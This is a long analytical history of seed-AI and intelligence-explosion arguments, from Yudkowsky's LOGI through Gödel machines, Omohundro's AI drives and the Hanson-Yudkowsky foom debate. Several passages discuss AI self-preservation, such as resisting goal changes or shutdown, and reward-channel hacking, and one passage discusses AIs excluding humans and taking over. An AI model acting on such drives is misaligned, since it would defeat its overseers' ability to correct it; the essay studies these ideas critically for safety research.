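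He cautioned that a second round of improvements might not be good enough to start a third. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, the second round will also be small, and the programmers' work will far outweigh it.

Yudkowsky also responded to the objection that an intelligence improving itself is circular and therefore impossible. The objection assumes that intelligence is a single, indivisible thing. If it is instead a high-level ability that rests on many simpler processes, the AI can improve its memory retrieval as a piece of software without ever facing a task called "improve yourself". This seems a good answer to the objection, but it leaves open whether improving the simpler processes makes the AI as a whole much smarter.

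### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky explained what would be new about this by dividing any process of improvement into an improver and the store of material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly the same while the store grows. His main example is human culture, in which people have gained knowledge faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to gain more, but their brains have stayed essentially the same. The evolution of the human line was also weak, since natural selection did not improve.

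In strong self-improvement, the results make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process like it, so he concluded only that, compared with the roughly exponential growth of culture, a seed AI might do much worse early on and much better later.

Suppose a constant improver adds 10% a year to its store, which therefore doubles about every seven years for as long as the process runs. Now suppose that each doubling of the store also doubles the improver's speed. The doublings then take about 7.3 years, 3.6 years, 1.8 years and so on. All of them fit into fifteen years, so something outside the process, such as the available hardware, would have to stop it. But if the same improver starts at a thousandth of the speed, its first doubling takes more than seven thousand years. That is too slow to be useful, so a young seed AI needs programmers to do nearly all the work, as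 Yudkowsky said.

Weak and strong self-improvement turned out to be hard to tell apart. On 27 February 2002, on the SL4 mailing list, Goertzel proposed three kinds of self-modification. In the first, a system keeps its low-level learning algorithms fixed and learns better high-level ones, as a human brain does. In the second, it also alters the lower levels, like a brain that could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct. In the third, it rebuilds itself completely, like a brain that could replace its neurons with some other structure.

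Yudkowsky replied with a passage very close to the one in LOGI. He classed human-style learning as weak self-improvement, and both altering neurons and replacing them as strong self-improvement. The difference between those last two seemed to him to be the difference between consciously changing a mind's contents and consciously changing its source code.

I don't want to lean too hard on a quick email, but the match is too neat.

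Goertzel's human-style system already improves some of its learning methods, just as a person who learns statistics gets better at learning from data. Because the part of the system that makes improvements also changes, this is a small degree of strong self-improvement by LOGI's definition, unless the gain is too small to matter.

Christian Szegedy, another member of the list, doubted that anyone could make Goertzel's three kinds mathematically precise. Almost any reasonably rich system can compute whatever another can, so the kinds could differ only in efficiency. To show a difference, Goertzel would have to pick relevant tasks and prove the minimum time one system needs for them, and such proofs are extremely hard to find.

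Goertzel had a practical reason to care about the levels. In a message that Samantha Atkins quoted in the same thread, he said that his new AI system, Novamente, would begin by rewriting its "schema" rather than its C++ source code. Schema were procedures, written in a simpler high-level language, that controlled how the system thought. The first version would run them about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++, and he hoped to cut that to ten times. He accepted the slowdown because schema kept the complexity manageable. Eugene Leitl objected that a system improving itself needs more computing resources, not fewer.

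A month later, in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) tried again to define the kinds of self-modification. He separated changes in a system's state that make it smarter from changes in the patterns by which it operates. He also wanted a category for changes to a system's basic components, and his example was an imagined chip that lets a brain do arithmetic at high speed. But learning a new skill also lets people do things they couldn't do before, and he was not sure the chip was different except in degree. He still thought a finite system would reach a limit if it never changed its basic components.

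Goertzel (2011), in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, built the vagueness into the definition. He counts learning as self-programming when it concerns the features that matter most to a system's intelligence, and he gives that set of features a fuzzy boundary. The same change can be self-programming in one design and ordinary learning in another. This definition suits Yudkowsky's argument better than his own match did. The build-up depends on how much each change helps the system find the next one, and a change to the source code may help less than a good new habit of thought.

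### A sense for code

Yudkowsky expected an AI to gain an early advantage in programming. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex, who has to paint a picture one pixel at a time. People have elaborate machinery for seeing and hearing, but they have to reason their way through code, which he thought was why programs break so easily.

If programmers learned to build senses for an AI at all, they could build one for code, which Yudkowsky called a "codic modality". The AI would use it to perceive a program's structure roughly as people see a scene, starting with a simple teaching language and working down to the machine code of its own hardware. An AI with such a sense might program better than people while still being worse than them at most other things.

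Yudkowsky's evidence was the optimising compiler, which has almost no intelligence. A good programmer can still beat a compiler on a short stretch of machine-level code. But programmers leave nearly all of that work to compilers, because compilers are fast and tireless and the programmers' time is better spent on design. He thought a more advanced AI could apply the same tireless effort to higher levels of a program.

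In a 1951 review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, I. J. Good had suggested that a machine would probably reach the point of surpassing a human when it could do its own programming. If Yudkowsky was right about the sense for code, a machine could do its own programming while still well below that point.

An AI could also gain from new hardware. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the front part of the brain grew sixfold, relative to that expected for a primate of the same size, in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Computing power was doubling every 18 months, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than hardware, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

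The argument does not explain how an AI that reads code well would know what to write. A sense for code would help an AI find a slow loop or a bug, but the AI would need a theory of its own mind to know which changes to its memory or concepts would make it smarter. LOGI also contains no design for the sense. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper describes the parts of a mind without showing how to build them.

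### The stages

Because these abilities could develop at different rates, Yudkowsky gave each its own scale, with four stages that he called epochs:

| Stage | Understanding of code | Kind of self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI can change code only in ways that leave the algorithm the same | It applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more | AI and programmer do no better than a programmer with an ordinary compiler |
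| 2 | It can change algorithms, using simple beliefs about what the code is for | It searches for improvements, and more computing power sometimes turns up a few more | The AI improves a handful of components, and the programmers do nearly everything else |
| 3 | It can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones | It always has many improvements in view, but only the programmers make it smart enough to see new kinds | The AI does a significant part of the work, and the programmers supply almost all the creativity |
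| 4 | It understands how its code produces its intelligence, and can add a new process that contributes to it | It sometimes makes itself smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

An AI can fit more than one row at once. It might understand code at stage 3 while contributing at stage 2, because the programmers are still much better than it is. Even at stage 4, when an AI can invent new mental processes, it may invent ones that are worse than those it already has.

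A stack is a pile of data from which a program always takes the most recent item, and programmers can build one in several ways. Unlike a stage 1 AI, an AI at stage 2 of understanding code would recognise that two quite different pieces of code are both stacks. Yudkowsky thought that no AI in 2002 could work out even this for itself.

Self-improvement in stage 2 can continue and still make little progress. Yudkowsky described it as an exponential investment for a linear return. If each improvement needs twice as much computing as the last, ten of them require 1,023 times as much as the first, and twenty require about a million times as much. Computers that get faster every year can't keep up for long. Eurisko reached about this stage, judging by Lenat's account.

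Another scale for overall intelligence runs from tool-level through "prehuman" to "infrahuman". He wrote that a general kitchen robot might be a prehuman chef, but a toaster oven is not. An infrahuman AI would have a mind of the same basic character as a human one but substantially weaker. To identify one, he suggested testing whether people who talk to it recognise a mind at the other end.

The last of these scales ends with the AI still below human level. The others end with programmers still leading the work and the AI only sometimes opening up new possibilities for itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the lists were incomplete and named what was missing: AI that does as much of the work as people, then more, and "open-ended self-improvement", which continues without any programmers. He had left these out because AI researchers treated the subject as taboo. Earlier claims of human-level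 AI had failed, and the field did not want to hear any more of them.

He then discussed the subject anyway, arguing that nothing suggests evolution had reached a limit when it produced humans, who are just the first species clever enough to ask the question. It would be an astonishing coincidence, he argued, if AI hit a barrier at exactly that level. He concluded that AI could stay below human level or above it for a long time, but could not stay "human-equivalent" for long.

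This is a strong argument against self-improvement stopping at the human level. It is a weaker argument against slow progress, because an AI that improves slowly throughout will also spend a long time in the human range. The human level could also matter without any coincidence, because programmers do most of the work in every stage Yudkowsky listed, and they may find it harder to help once the AI understands itself better than they do. He could answer that the AI can do the programmers' job by then, but a single AI equal to one programmer adds only one member to the team, unless it is much faster or runs in many copies.

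### What "small" meant

Later definitions often make a seed AI sound much simpler than this. The *Seed AI* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes an AI that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It would probably start with "minimal intelligence" and evolve to the human level or beyond over many iterations. On this reading, programmers only have to write a small program and let it run. The entry cites LOGI.

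Yudkowsky rejected that plan in LOGI. "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", he wrote, and he called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, not an easy way to get AI. A program that started without substantial intelligence would never get past the first stage of understanding code, and would remain an optimising compiler.

The seed could do little compared with a human mind, but Yudkowsky warned that "primitive" did not mean simple, and that even a primitive mind might need a tremendous number of working parts. The week before his exchange with Goertzel, he guessed on another mailing list that building general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, making that intelligence improve itself 10%, and making it Friendly the remaining 10%.

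An earlier work plan shows what the 80% might involve. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message about the Institute's design for general intelligence, Yudkowsky (2001) starts with getting the parts to work separately, then together, to produce a single thought that the programmers have arranged in advance. The programmers would next build the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, followed by "three" and "number". Then they would delete "three" and see whether the AI could form it again. He guessed that the AI might learn tic-tac-toe along the way. All of this was groundwork, and he said he had left out much that had to happen before even the first milestone.

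The common reading does have some basis. In that plan, Eurisko-style rules that improve other rules run in the background from the start, and Yudkowsky called the whole first stage "unintelligent self-modification". Some people on the mailing lists also hoped that a seed would spare them the hard part. When Leitl predicted that engineers would fail to write a general intelligence by hand, Atkins answered, "So we do a seed." An earlier version of LessWrong's entry, which used the phrase "simple but general AI", was closer to LOGI, though Yudkowsky would have objected to "simple".

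Yudkowsky also never ruled out the minimal program. Evolution produced general intelligence without having any, so in theory a self-improving program might do the same. This disturbed him because he could not think of a way to give such a program human morals. In the 2001 plan, he had written that he knew of many abilities that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but not which of them were necessary. Anyone designing for safety therefore had to assume that a takeoff could begin during the first stage. He expected it to come later, after the AI had begun to think in a humanlike way but well before it equalled people. He planned to build a much larger program, and he regarded a small one that grew by itself as an accident to guard against.

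### Dominoes and neutrons

Whether improvements die out or keep coming depends on what each one leads to. Yudkowsky compared the process to climbing a ladder, where the AI has to see enough from each rung to reach the next. He also compared it to dominoes, where the arrangement of the tiles determines whether one falls or the whole row does, so nobody can predict the outcome by examining a single tile.

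LOGI gives no numbers for this, but the arithmetic of the 1998 argument still applies if we count improvements instead of measuring their sizes. Suppose each improvement triggers *k* more on average. The total, including the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is 2 at *k* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

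When *k* is close to 1, a small increase in it greatly raises the total number of improvements. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the total from 10 to 100. An AI could therefore look unimpressive for years and then become far more productive after one more modest advance.

But *k* can change. Suppose it is 1.5 for three rounds, while easy improvements remain, and 0.5 after that. The rounds bring 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 improvements, then fewer each time, for a total of 11.5. For those first three rounds, the process looks exactly like the start of an explosion. The formula also counts every improvement equally, however little it adds to the AI's intelligence.

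In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) made the same argument by analogy with a nuclear reactor. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite that sustained a chain reaction. Such a reaction grows if each fission causes more than one other on average, and dies away if it causes fewer than one. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might likewise make "a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold of criticality".

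The reactor illustrates a threshold better than it illustrates a sudden jump. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the pile's *k* as 1.0006 and discusses the danger if some unknown effect had pushed it to 1.02. At 1.0006 a reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double, and at 1.02 it needs 35. A round of neutrons takes a fraction of a second. If an AI needed a week to design and test each round of improvements, doubling its rate of progress would take 22 years at the lower figure and eight months at the higher one. So an AI could pass the threshold without anything like a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff would also require the AI to be far enough past the threshold and its rounds to be short enough.

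Fermi's team also counted neutrons as the pile grew, so they could tell in advance roughly when it would become critical. Nobody in 2002 had a way to count improvements to a mind. Unlike neutrons, these improvements differ from one another, and the easy ones may run out, while the pile had plenty of uranium left to split.

Yudkowsky gave no estimate of *k* in LOGI and admitted that nobody knew at what point open-ended self-improvement would begin. He argued that people should therefore not assume the point is far away. That is fair, but not knowing gives equally little reason to think it is near. The economist Robin Hanson later disputed the whole picture with him at length, in exchanges that MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). That same year, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still listed as an open question what returns an AI would get from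 using its intelligence to improve itself.

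## 2003 to 2008: From designing a mind to proving that its goals survive

By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky had written one long text about a seed AI's goals and another about its mind, and he no longer thought he was ready to build such an AI. Over the next few years he turned to the question of how anyone could know that a program would still have the same goals after rewriting itself thousands of times. He wanted the answer to be about as reliable as a mathematical proof.

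### Why he stopped

Yudkowsky gave his own account in two essays of September 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces the change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. After he put a draft of LOGI online, a reader named Emil Gilliam had remarked that the AI in it looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could never understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. He later called this an excuse. He had stuck to the human brain because he didn't understand intelligence, just as people who don't understand flight assume that a flying machine needs feathers.

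The story involved a physical effect, neither a mind nor evolution, that forced a certain outcome and whatever earlier events it required. Until then he had thought of blind natural selection and intelligent foresight as two opposites. The effect was a third example, which led him to look for what all three had in common. He settled on the idea of an "optimization process", anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes.

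This change had practical consequences. An optimization process has only a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. With a different utility function, the same machinery pursues different outcomes. Nothing in this description would make it notice that its goal is silly, as people may imagine a mind eventually would.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had not been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything in reach into paperclips, so he had treated Friendly AI as a sensible precaution. Now he was sure it could, and he concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity. As far as the design was coherent enough to do anything, it would have converted the universe into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

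*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. He had built careful arguments for pressing ahead without full knowledge, but he saw that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't reduce the risk. So he decided to stop and say "I'm not ready", which he found hard because AI researchers gave some credit to people who were ready to write code and only needed funding, but none to people who were still working out what to write. Goertzel objected in the comments that academics already called this theoretical AI research, and that plenty of them did it.

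Yudkowsky is recalling events from six years earlier, and he warns that he isn't certain of their order or even the year. But his account fits with the Institute cancelling its programming language in 2003, and with his writing about proofs by January 2005.

### What he kept

In July 2006 the AI researcher Eric Baum praised LOGI on the SL4 list and agreed that intelligence must involve depth and complexity. Yudkowsky replied that he no longer called things complex unless he knew specifically how they were complex. He argued that calling intelligence an "emergent" product of neurons predicts nothing more than calling it a "magical" one. He still thought LOGI was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, a much smaller claim than he had made for it in 2002.

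He also still believed in strong self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, though he now claimed only that it should be possible to build some minds that strongly improve themselves. Baum doubted that weak and strong self-improvement were really different, because an intelligent system might keep a simple, fixed top level, like an auctioneer who accepts the highest bid, and become much smarter by improving everything underneath. Human culture had arguably done this already, through inventions such as the axiomatic method.

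Yudkowsky answered, in what he admitted was a cheap shot, that people cannot make their neurons run at 200 million steps a second instead of 200 by thinking. That is a fair point about hardware. For the brain's built-in software, he said only that it was "a good bet" that similar gains were possible.

Yudkowsky kept CFAI's argument that an AI judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. He gave up the idea that an AI could safely rewrite itself without a fixed target that it was sure to preserve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) lists self-modification by trial and error, as in directed evolution, among the easy ways to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky considered keeping a fixed target through self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory, and expected the hard part to be finding a target that would not kill everyone. Preserving the target turned out to be harder than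 he expected, and MIRI spent much of the following decade on the Löbian obstacle to it.

Yudkowsky set out the new approach most clearly in a 2005 post to SL4, *Technical definitions of FAI*, where he defined Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An invariant is a property that stays the same through every change, as a deck still has 52 cards after any number of shuffles. To make an AI Friendly in this sense, someone would have to work out which invariants allow such proofs, build an AI that proves it follows one, find a reliable way to turn a human intention into an invariant, and start with a good intention.

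The third task kept another idea from CFAI, that the AI should treat its own design as the work of fallible people. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check its code against the invariant, and also to check the invariant against what its programmers had meant. He asked for near-certainty about the transistors, but suggested about 90% for this second check. If the AI's safety depends on that check, the whole system is at most about 90% reliable, however strict the other proofs are.

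### A program that rewrites itself only after a proof

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already published a theoretical design for a program of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

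The program starts with two parts that share the computer's time. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. It works like this:

1. The programmers give the machine axioms, statements it accepts without proof. These describe the hardware, the starting software, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever they know about the environment. They also state the goal as a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
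2. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. Each can propose new code for the machine and try to prove that switching to it pays. A proof can grow only by an axiom, a valid inference or a direct reading of the machine's own memory, so no invalid step can slip in.
3. When a proof ends in the statement the machine is looking for, called the target theorem, the machine checks that there is still time to act on it. It then hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved by the hardware. Even the proof searcher can go.

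A program can contain a full description of itself without being infinitely long, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

In simplified notation, the target theorem is

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

where *u* is expected utility and *t* is slightly in the future, because the checking takes time. The right-hand side includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose the current program would earn 100 points if it never changed, and some new code would earn 110. If searching for longer would lead on average to 130, the theorem is false for the new code, and the machine keeps searching.

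Schmidhuber calls the resulting switch "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the present searcher would find, judged by the machine's own axioms and utility function. The new code need not be the best possible program, or even a good one. The result also requires consistent axioms, because a contradiction would let the machine prove that any rewrite is an improvement.

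The expected utility of new code includes the effects of any later rewrites it would make, so the machine has a reason to reject code that would go on to ruin itself. In principle, this answers the worry that goals will erode a little with each rewrite.

### What the proofs cost and what they leave out

Gödel also showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some real improvements because it can't prove they would help. It also has to ignore any whose proof would take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber was not troubled by the missing proofs, since "humans cannot do much either" without them.

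This is not convincing. Programmers often improve software by making a change and measuring the result, without proving anything. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning programs worked this way. They modified themselves, keeping a change if it seemed to speed up their rewards and undoing it otherwise. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the earlier programs had run and solved a difficult task.

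The search could also take too long to be practical. In Schmidhuber's example of an initial proof searcher, a proof-writing program gets a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the search can take about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second.

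Schmidhuber proved that this search is optimal in the sense that its running time grows no faster with the difficulty of the problem than that of the best proof-writing program. But this ignores constant factors, and here the constant is 10²⁰. He knew that such factors matter and expected the machine to reduce them by rewriting its searcher, but it would still have to find the first proof with the slow searcher. He pointed out that some useful proofs might be short, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a routine is worth the small effort of installing the faster version. Nobody knew how much the machine could improve through easy proofs alone.

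For Friendly AI, the more serious problem is the utility function. A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better by the current one. This rule protects bad goals as well as good ones. CFAI made the same argument, but with a prediction instead of a proof. Schmidhuber noted that in environments he called "uninteresting", where the greatest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action forever, the machine may delete most of its software and just repeat that action.

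Yudkowsky worried about almost the same case in his 2005 post. He imagined a self-improving version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. People reward it by pressing a green button, and it provably keeps the goal of maximising its "reward channel". But it might redefine the channel as an internal counter that it can increase by itself, which would make the proof useless even though it still held.

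### Checking an AI as engineers check a chip

Yudkowsky made his own proposal for verified self-modification in the 2006 draft chapter that compared an intelligence explosion with a nuclear reactor. The chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He started from computer chips, which manufacturers cannot patch after selling them. To make sure a chip with 155 million transistors works, engineers prove parts of its design correct. A person chooses the next intermediate result, a complicated program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step.

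The work is divided this way because people are inventive but make mistakes, while the theorem-proving programs of the time were reliable but could not cope with the exponential number of possible steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine the two abilities, inventing large changes to its own code and verifying them with extreme reliability. A program can check a proof of ten billion steps as reliably as a proof of ten. He cited Schmidhuber for a related idea but did not develop his own into a design.

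Yudkowsky wanted to verify the AI's goals because nobody could verify its actions in advance. A chess player can't predict a stronger opponent's every move, since that would require playing at least as well, but can easily predict that the opponent will win. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) makes the same point about Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Someone inspecting its code can see that it searches for winning positions, but not that it will win.

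They add that an AI may need to make a million changes to its code in a row, none of them catastrophic. This is why ordinary engineering standards are too low. If each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of damaging the goals unnoticed, they survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Chance of damage per rewrite | Goals intact after 1,000 rewrites | Goals intact after 1,000,000 rewrites |
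|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.999% | 99% |

Testing alone cannot realistically establish the error rate in the bottom row. To be 95% confident of it, engineers would have to observe about 300 million rewrites with no failures. Proof is attractive because it might give that confidence before the first rewrite.

The table assumes that each rewrite's risk is independent, but rewrites often share the errors that proofs miss. If there is a 5% chance that the axioms misdescribe the hardware in some way that matters, that chance is still 5% after a million flawless proofs from those axioms. Schmidhuber accepted that real hardware makes mistakes and suggested that a realistic machine should prove only that its claims are true with a certain probability.

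Chip engineers can also state exactly what it means for a chip to multiply two numbers correctly, whereas nobody had a comparable statement of what is good for people. Yudkowsky's chapter gives the example of an AI whose goal comes from a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces. The AI works well during development, when it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Verified rewriting would not prevent this, because it would preserve the goal the AI already had.

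The example was aimed at the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed building machines that love humans by teaching them to recognise happiness. Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. In his design, people's agreement would keep correcting what the machine recognised as happiness. That could help while the machine depended on people's honest reactions, but the design would need another safeguard once the machine could manipulate those reactions.

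### Whether an AI would protect its goals anyway

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals even if nobody designed them to. The paper's abstract, on his website Self-Aware Systems (2007), applies this to "almost all systems". A self-improving system achieves its goals better if it acts consistently, roughly like the rational person economists imagine. So, as in CFAI, it will try to protect its utility function from modification. It will also try to prevent corruption of whatever measures its success.

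Omohundro described a tendency that appears unless somebody designs against it, and he discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. An AI could have reason to do this if people were about to switch it off because one of its goals frightened them, since giving up that goal might be the best way to achieve the rest.

An AI can also try to keep its goals and fail. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues illustrate the tendency to preserve goals with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They say that most utility functions should be stable in the same way, provided that the AI can correctly predict how its changes will affect it. That is a demanding condition, because an AI that speeds up its memory may not realise that the change also makes it overlook certain kinds of harm when it compares plans. Omohundro's argument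 explains why the AI would try to avoid such mistakes, but not how often it would make them.

It is also unclear when the tendency would start. Eurisko's rule H59 corrupted the program's measure of success, the opposite of what Omohundro predicted, but Eurisko had no overall utility function by which this would have counted as a loss. A young seed AI might go through many rewrites before it was coherent enough to defend its goals, and by then those goals might not be the ones its programmers had intended.

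### The argument about waiting

Yudkowsky's new standard meant a long delay, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, thought this was a mistake. Commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he understood the plan as solving Friendliness first and building a powerful AI afterwards. He wrote that people who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss something important. He added that it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody else would get there first.

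Yudkowsky answered that research on Friendly AI was research on general AI with the unstable designs ruled out, and that nobody could add "do the right thing" later as a module. Legg replied that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods was still unlikely to affect the future. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in building an AI sooner if nobody knew it was safe.

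Legg was right about the race, as the Institute never built a general AI. Nesov's reply is a good reason for the Institute not to launch an unsafe AI, but it doesn't prevent anyone else from launching one. To help with that, the Institute's theory would have to be useful to whoever built a general AI first. Legg's worry about working without a concrete design was harder to answer. The Gödel machine was the most detailed design available for a program that rewrites itself safely. It specified exactly how to approve a rewrite, but left finding good rewrites to a search that could take millions of years.

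## 2007 to 2014: Whether one self-improving system could outrun everyone else

Shane Legg's warning that somebody else would build a powerful AI first is most serious if that AI can then outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI could start improving itself and, within weeks or perhaps a couple of years, become more capable than the rest of the world combined. For that to happen, the growth has to be fast and stay inside one project.

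Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, using the word "foom" for such a takeoff. Hanson thought the world economy might come to double every week or month instead of every sixteen years or so, probably because of software copies of scanned human brains. But he expected that growth to involve many firms that depend on one another, so that no single project could pull far ahead of the rest.

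### A team with better tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to make better tools, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

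The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

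Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved the wrong part of the process. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but most of the work of writing happens in the brain, which the word processor doesn't improve. If Engelbart overestimated the effort lost to using a typewriter by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on outside technology. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up that progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both limits because it could improve the mind that does the work and gradually take over the work that outsiders do.

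That explains Engelbart's failure well, but the same arithmetic applies to a young AI that relies on other people's chips, electricity and programming. Suppose it takes over 90% of the work behind its own progress and does that part instantly. The remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the project runs only ten times faster. To speed it up much more than that, the AI has to take over nearly all of the work.

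Hanson thought futurists regularly underestimated how hard it is to be self-sufficient. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he complained that they imagine space colonies, factories and AIs as self-sufficient, like small tribes. Isolated groups become more capable over time, he argued, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. Yudkowsky's best candidate for an exception was nanotechnology, since a factory that builds things from atoms would need few suppliers. But he granted that self-replicating factories might arrive gradually, in many countries at about the same time.

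### Whether improvements would spread

A project can't keep its lead for long if its competitors can copy or buy whatever it discovers. Yudkowsky expected this to be difficult for AIs. Two copies of the same program that each see an apple for the first time will store what they learn in different ways, and programs with different designs will have even less in common. In 2008 AI researchers shared databases of examples, but they almost never transferred what one program had learned to another. An AI could install an improvement in its own code far more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI built differently, so he expected the gains to stay within the AI that made them and compound.

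Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always start with a confusing variety of designs, as cars did when some ran on steam. Then people find out what works, the designs converge, and competitors share standards. He thought AI would develop the same way. He also divided an AI into its architecture, the basic design that is hardest to change in pieces, and its content, the many smaller parts that builders can swap. If AIs improve mainly by collecting content, a whole industry can share it and no project gets far ahead. A single project has a better chance of getting far ahead if most of the improvement comes from a few deep insights about architecture.

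Hanson considered twenty insights that each double a system's power. Together they would multiply it by about a million, which he called "nowhere near enough". He put the requirement for taking over the world at roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person. That takes 34 doublings, only 14 more than he had allowed, though an AI that starts well below human level would need more. The harder condition is that each insight has to make the AI just good enough to find the next one, before anybody copies it. Hanson had seen no evidence that AI contained such a closely spaced series of insights, and Yudkowsky didn't produce any.

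Later developments in AI count against some of what both Hanson and Yudkowsky said. Most leading language models use versions of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. That fits Hanson's expectation that designs would converge. But developers trained these models on enormous amounts of text, and Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky had scorned the hope of getting AI from neural networks that nobody understood.

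Yudkowsky also had a fallback argument for the case where the AIs share everything and take off together. People still couldn't install the improvements, he argued, because their neurons are slow and nobody can rewrite them. Humanity would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology, surrounded by countries that can. Hanson replied that the AIs would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't risk it by robbing people. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to exclude slow, defenceless humans from its protection.

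Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange. Legal systems have often protected property rights within one group while denying them to another, so the AIs could keep their institutions and still exclude people. If so, the case for making AI Friendly doesn't depend on the claim that a single project would win, which Hanson had attacked most effectively.

### What an AI gets back from becoming smarter

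In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as an investment, in which an AI spends some of its thinking on becoming better at thinking. He counted anything that adds to its problem-solving ability as self-improvement, such as rewriting its code, building a successor or paying for more computers. The factor *k* from the reactor analogy measures how much extra thinking the AI gets in return, and he described three cases.

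In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work, so an AI that invests *w* units of work gets back only log(*w*). With base-10 logarithms, an AI that invests a million units gets back 6. If it adds those 6 to the original million and invests the total, it gets back 6.000003, so reinvesting gains it almost nothing.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, as in today's economy. AIs do a growing share of the world's thinking and growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

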